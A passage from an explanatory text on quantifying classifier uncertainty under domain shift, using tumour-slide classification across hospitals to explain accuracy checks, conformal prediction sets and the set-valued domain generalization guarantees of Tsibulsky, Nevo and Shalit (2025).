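Getting some diagnoses is usually better. If a pathologist checks 100 randomly chosen slides from the sixth hospital and the classifier is right on 80, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is four percentage points. This check doesn't require a training partition or any assumption about the shift. It is less useful for rare groups, since 100 slides might include only one or two examples of a rare tumour type.

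### Predicting a set of labels

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of labels. It might return "tumour" for a clear slide and "tumour or healthy" for an unclear one, which a pathologist should then examine. Always returning both labels would never miss a tumour but would be useless, so the sets should be as small as possible.

Conformal prediction, the standard way to produce sets of labels with a coverage guarantee, needs no domain partition. A team with slides merged from several hospitals can hold some out and set a threshold so that the label sets contain the correct label for at least 90% of the held-out slides. The guarantee then applies to new slides from the same mixture of hospitals, but not to slides from a new hospital.

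Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, aim for a guarantee that covers new domains. For a set predictor $h$ and a domain $e$, they define the loss

$$\mathcal L(h,e)=\max_{y}\;P_e\big(y\notin h(X)\mid Y=y\big),$$

the share of examples whose correct label is missing from the set, for whichever class has the largest such share. A predictor succeeds in a hospital if this loss is below a chosen threshold $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the sets must include "tumour" for more than 90% of tumour slides and "healthy" for more than 90% of healthy ones. The goal is to make the share of hospitals where the predictor fails as small as possible.

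The guarantee requires the training domains to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new one. The number of domains needed is of order

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the estimated share of failures and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee does not hold. The number $v$ measures how flexible the predictors are. It is the largest number of domains for which some predictor in the class can succeed on any chosen subset and fail on the rest.

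For linear predictors with more than one input feature, Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that $v$ is infinite unless the possible domains are restricted. No number of training hospitals is then enough for this kind of guarantee. They obtain a finite number by assuming that the features of each class are normally distributed in every domain, and that the covariance matrix of a class differs between domains only by a scale factor. If a linear predictor succeeds in every training domain, it then fails in at most a share $\epsilon$ of new domains, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the number of training domains is of order

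$$\frac{|\mathcal Y|^2\big(d+\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $d$ the number of features. With two classes, ten features, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 5,500 domains, up to an unknown constant factor. A team that treats hospitals as domains could not collect that many, but it might be possible if each patient is a domain with many scans, as in one of the paper's examples.

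The method needs to know the domain of every training slide, but not of a new slide. Suppose a predictor includes "tumour" for 99% of tumour slides in four hospitals and 79% in the fifth. If each hospital has the same number of tumour slides, the pooled figure is 95%. A team without the partition would therefore think the predictor had met a 90% requirement, even though it failed that requirement in the fifth hospital.

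Tsibulsky and colleagues also describe earlier methods that start from a single training domain and use unlabelled data from the test domain. This setting is closer to that of a team with merged data. Guan and Tibshirani (2022) guarantee recall for each class in this setting. A related method by Wang and Qiao (2023) assumes that each class looks the same in every domain, and a new scanner would break that assumption.
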